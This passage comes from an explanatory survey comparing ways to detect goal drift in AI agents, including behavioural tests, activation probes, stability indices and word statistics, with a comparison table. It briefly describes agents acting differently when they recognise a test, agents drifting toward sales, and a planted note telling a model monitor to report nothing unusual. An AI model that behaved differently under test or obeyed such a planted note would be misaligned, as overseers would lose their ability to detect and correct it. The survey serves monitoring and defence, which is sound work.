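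Behavioural tests are the reference standard for the other methods, but they miss situations that nobody thought to test, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. They can also miss a change in the agent's reasons if its behaviour stays the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons. It suggests tracking embeddings of the agent's stated reasoning and treating a large, lasting shift as a reason for review rather than proof of drift.

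A good test should also distinguish a lost goal from a goal attached to the wrong object. Arjmandi tried this with a game-playing agent whose plan was kept in a separate store that ordinary code consulted. The agent departed from the plan on essentially every scored step with the store switched off, and on none with it on. It made no wrong-object errors in either case.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent without the store never saw the plan used to score it, so it could hardly have followed that plan. Other code stopped wrong-object errors even when Arjmandi removed the feature meant to prevent them. The main result also comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs.

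The distinction is still useful, because a word count could miss wrong-object errors entirely. "Sent the refund" reads the same whoever received the money.

### Scores computed from full logs

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures of an agent system. They cover response consistency (30% of the score), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and limits on behaviour, such as how often people have to intervene (20%). The method flags drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

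The evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows, in which drifting agents succeeded at 51% of tasks and stable ones at 87%. Those figures depend on how Rath built the simulation and don't show how often real agents drift. The index also averages many measures, which can hide an important change in one of them. Each tool measure has a weight of about 8% (a third of 25%), so if an agent's choice of tools went from perfectly stable to completely different, the index would fall by only 0.08.

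In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) use a statistic closer to PMI. It measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the next one, given the message before it. When they swapped in messages from other turns, the measured effect fell by 87% to 92%, so the statistic responds to real connections. But only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model gave a clear reading for the model's side. The researchers did not test whether changes in the statistic detect drift, or how often they would raise false alarms.

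### The methods side by side

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Evidence | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | Very low | Notes | No test on agents known to have changed goals | Lasting changes in what an agent writes about |
| Language model as reader | Moderate, rising with the amount of text | Notes or transcripts | Kappa of 0.37 between two models judging stale facts (Fan and colleagues) | Changes in goals, priorities or stated reasons that appear in the text |
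| Embeddings with anchors | Low | User's requests | AUC of 0.84 to 0.92 on 100 invented requests (Wang) | Requests that resemble known mistakes |
| Scoring memories by their effects | Low in use, high for training | Memories, task history and replays of the agent | AUC of 0.83 to 0.94 on poisoned memories (Pan and colleagues) | Actions changed by a single memory |
| Activation probes | Low in use, but needs labelled runs | The model's activations | AUC of up to 0.989 for failed tasks on small models (*Goal-Drift Probes*) | Approaching failure, whether or not the goal has changed |
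| Repeated behavioural tests | High | A copy of the agent | Measured drift directly in simulated trading (Menon and colleagues) | Changes in any choice the tests cover |
| Scoring against a stored plan | High, because it must be built into the agent | The agent's software and actions | One game, three runs per condition (Arjmandi) | Abandoned goals and, in principle, goals attached to the wrong object |
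| Agent Stability Index | Moderate | Full logs | Simulation only (Rath) | Broad changes across many measures |
| Dependence between messages | Low | Prompts and responses | No test of detection (Hafez and colleagues) | Changes in how far one message shapes the next |

The AUCs can't be used to rank the methods, because each comes from a different task.

### Whether a capable reader makes counting unnecessary

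No published study appears to have compared word statistics with a language model's reading of the same memory files from agents known to have drifted. Wang's keyword test is the closest, but it used single requests. The study of 805 memory snapshots tested whether statistics tracked falling accuracy, but it did not compare them with a language model's reading.

One reason to count words is that the same files always give the same counts. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that adding an unpredictable judge to an unpredictable agent makes the instability worse, and uses fixed algorithms to check the agent's steps instead. Counts are also easy to audit. If a program reports that "refund" and "urgent" appear together in eight paragraphs, the owner can read all eight. And a planted note that tells readers to report nothing unusual might influence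 a language model, but a program that only counts words doesn't follow instructions in the text.

However, a repeatable method can give the same wrong answer every time. A capable reader can make many of the corrections that word statistics need, such as grouping synonyms, ignoring templates and allowing for a spring sale, without special preparation. Such a reader also needs far less text. A single note that reads "offers before repairs from now on" could alert the reader on the first day, whereas a change in the PMI of two rare words may take years to establish.

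Counting words has a better chance of detecting gradual change. If the assistant's notes move from service to sales over six months, a model that reads one day at a time may find each day's notes reasonable. A model given all six months might notice the trend, and one that can run code could count the words itself. The owner would then get the figures and an explanation to check against the mandate.

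Someone with thousands of agents could use word counts to choose which files the model reads first, but should still have it read the others if they can afford it. In the earlier example, a word monitor caught eight of ten drifting agents, so a model that read only the flagged files would miss the other two. An owner with one assistant can have a model read everything and use counts to check its claims. If the model reports that refunds have vanished from the notes, searching for the word will show whether that is true.
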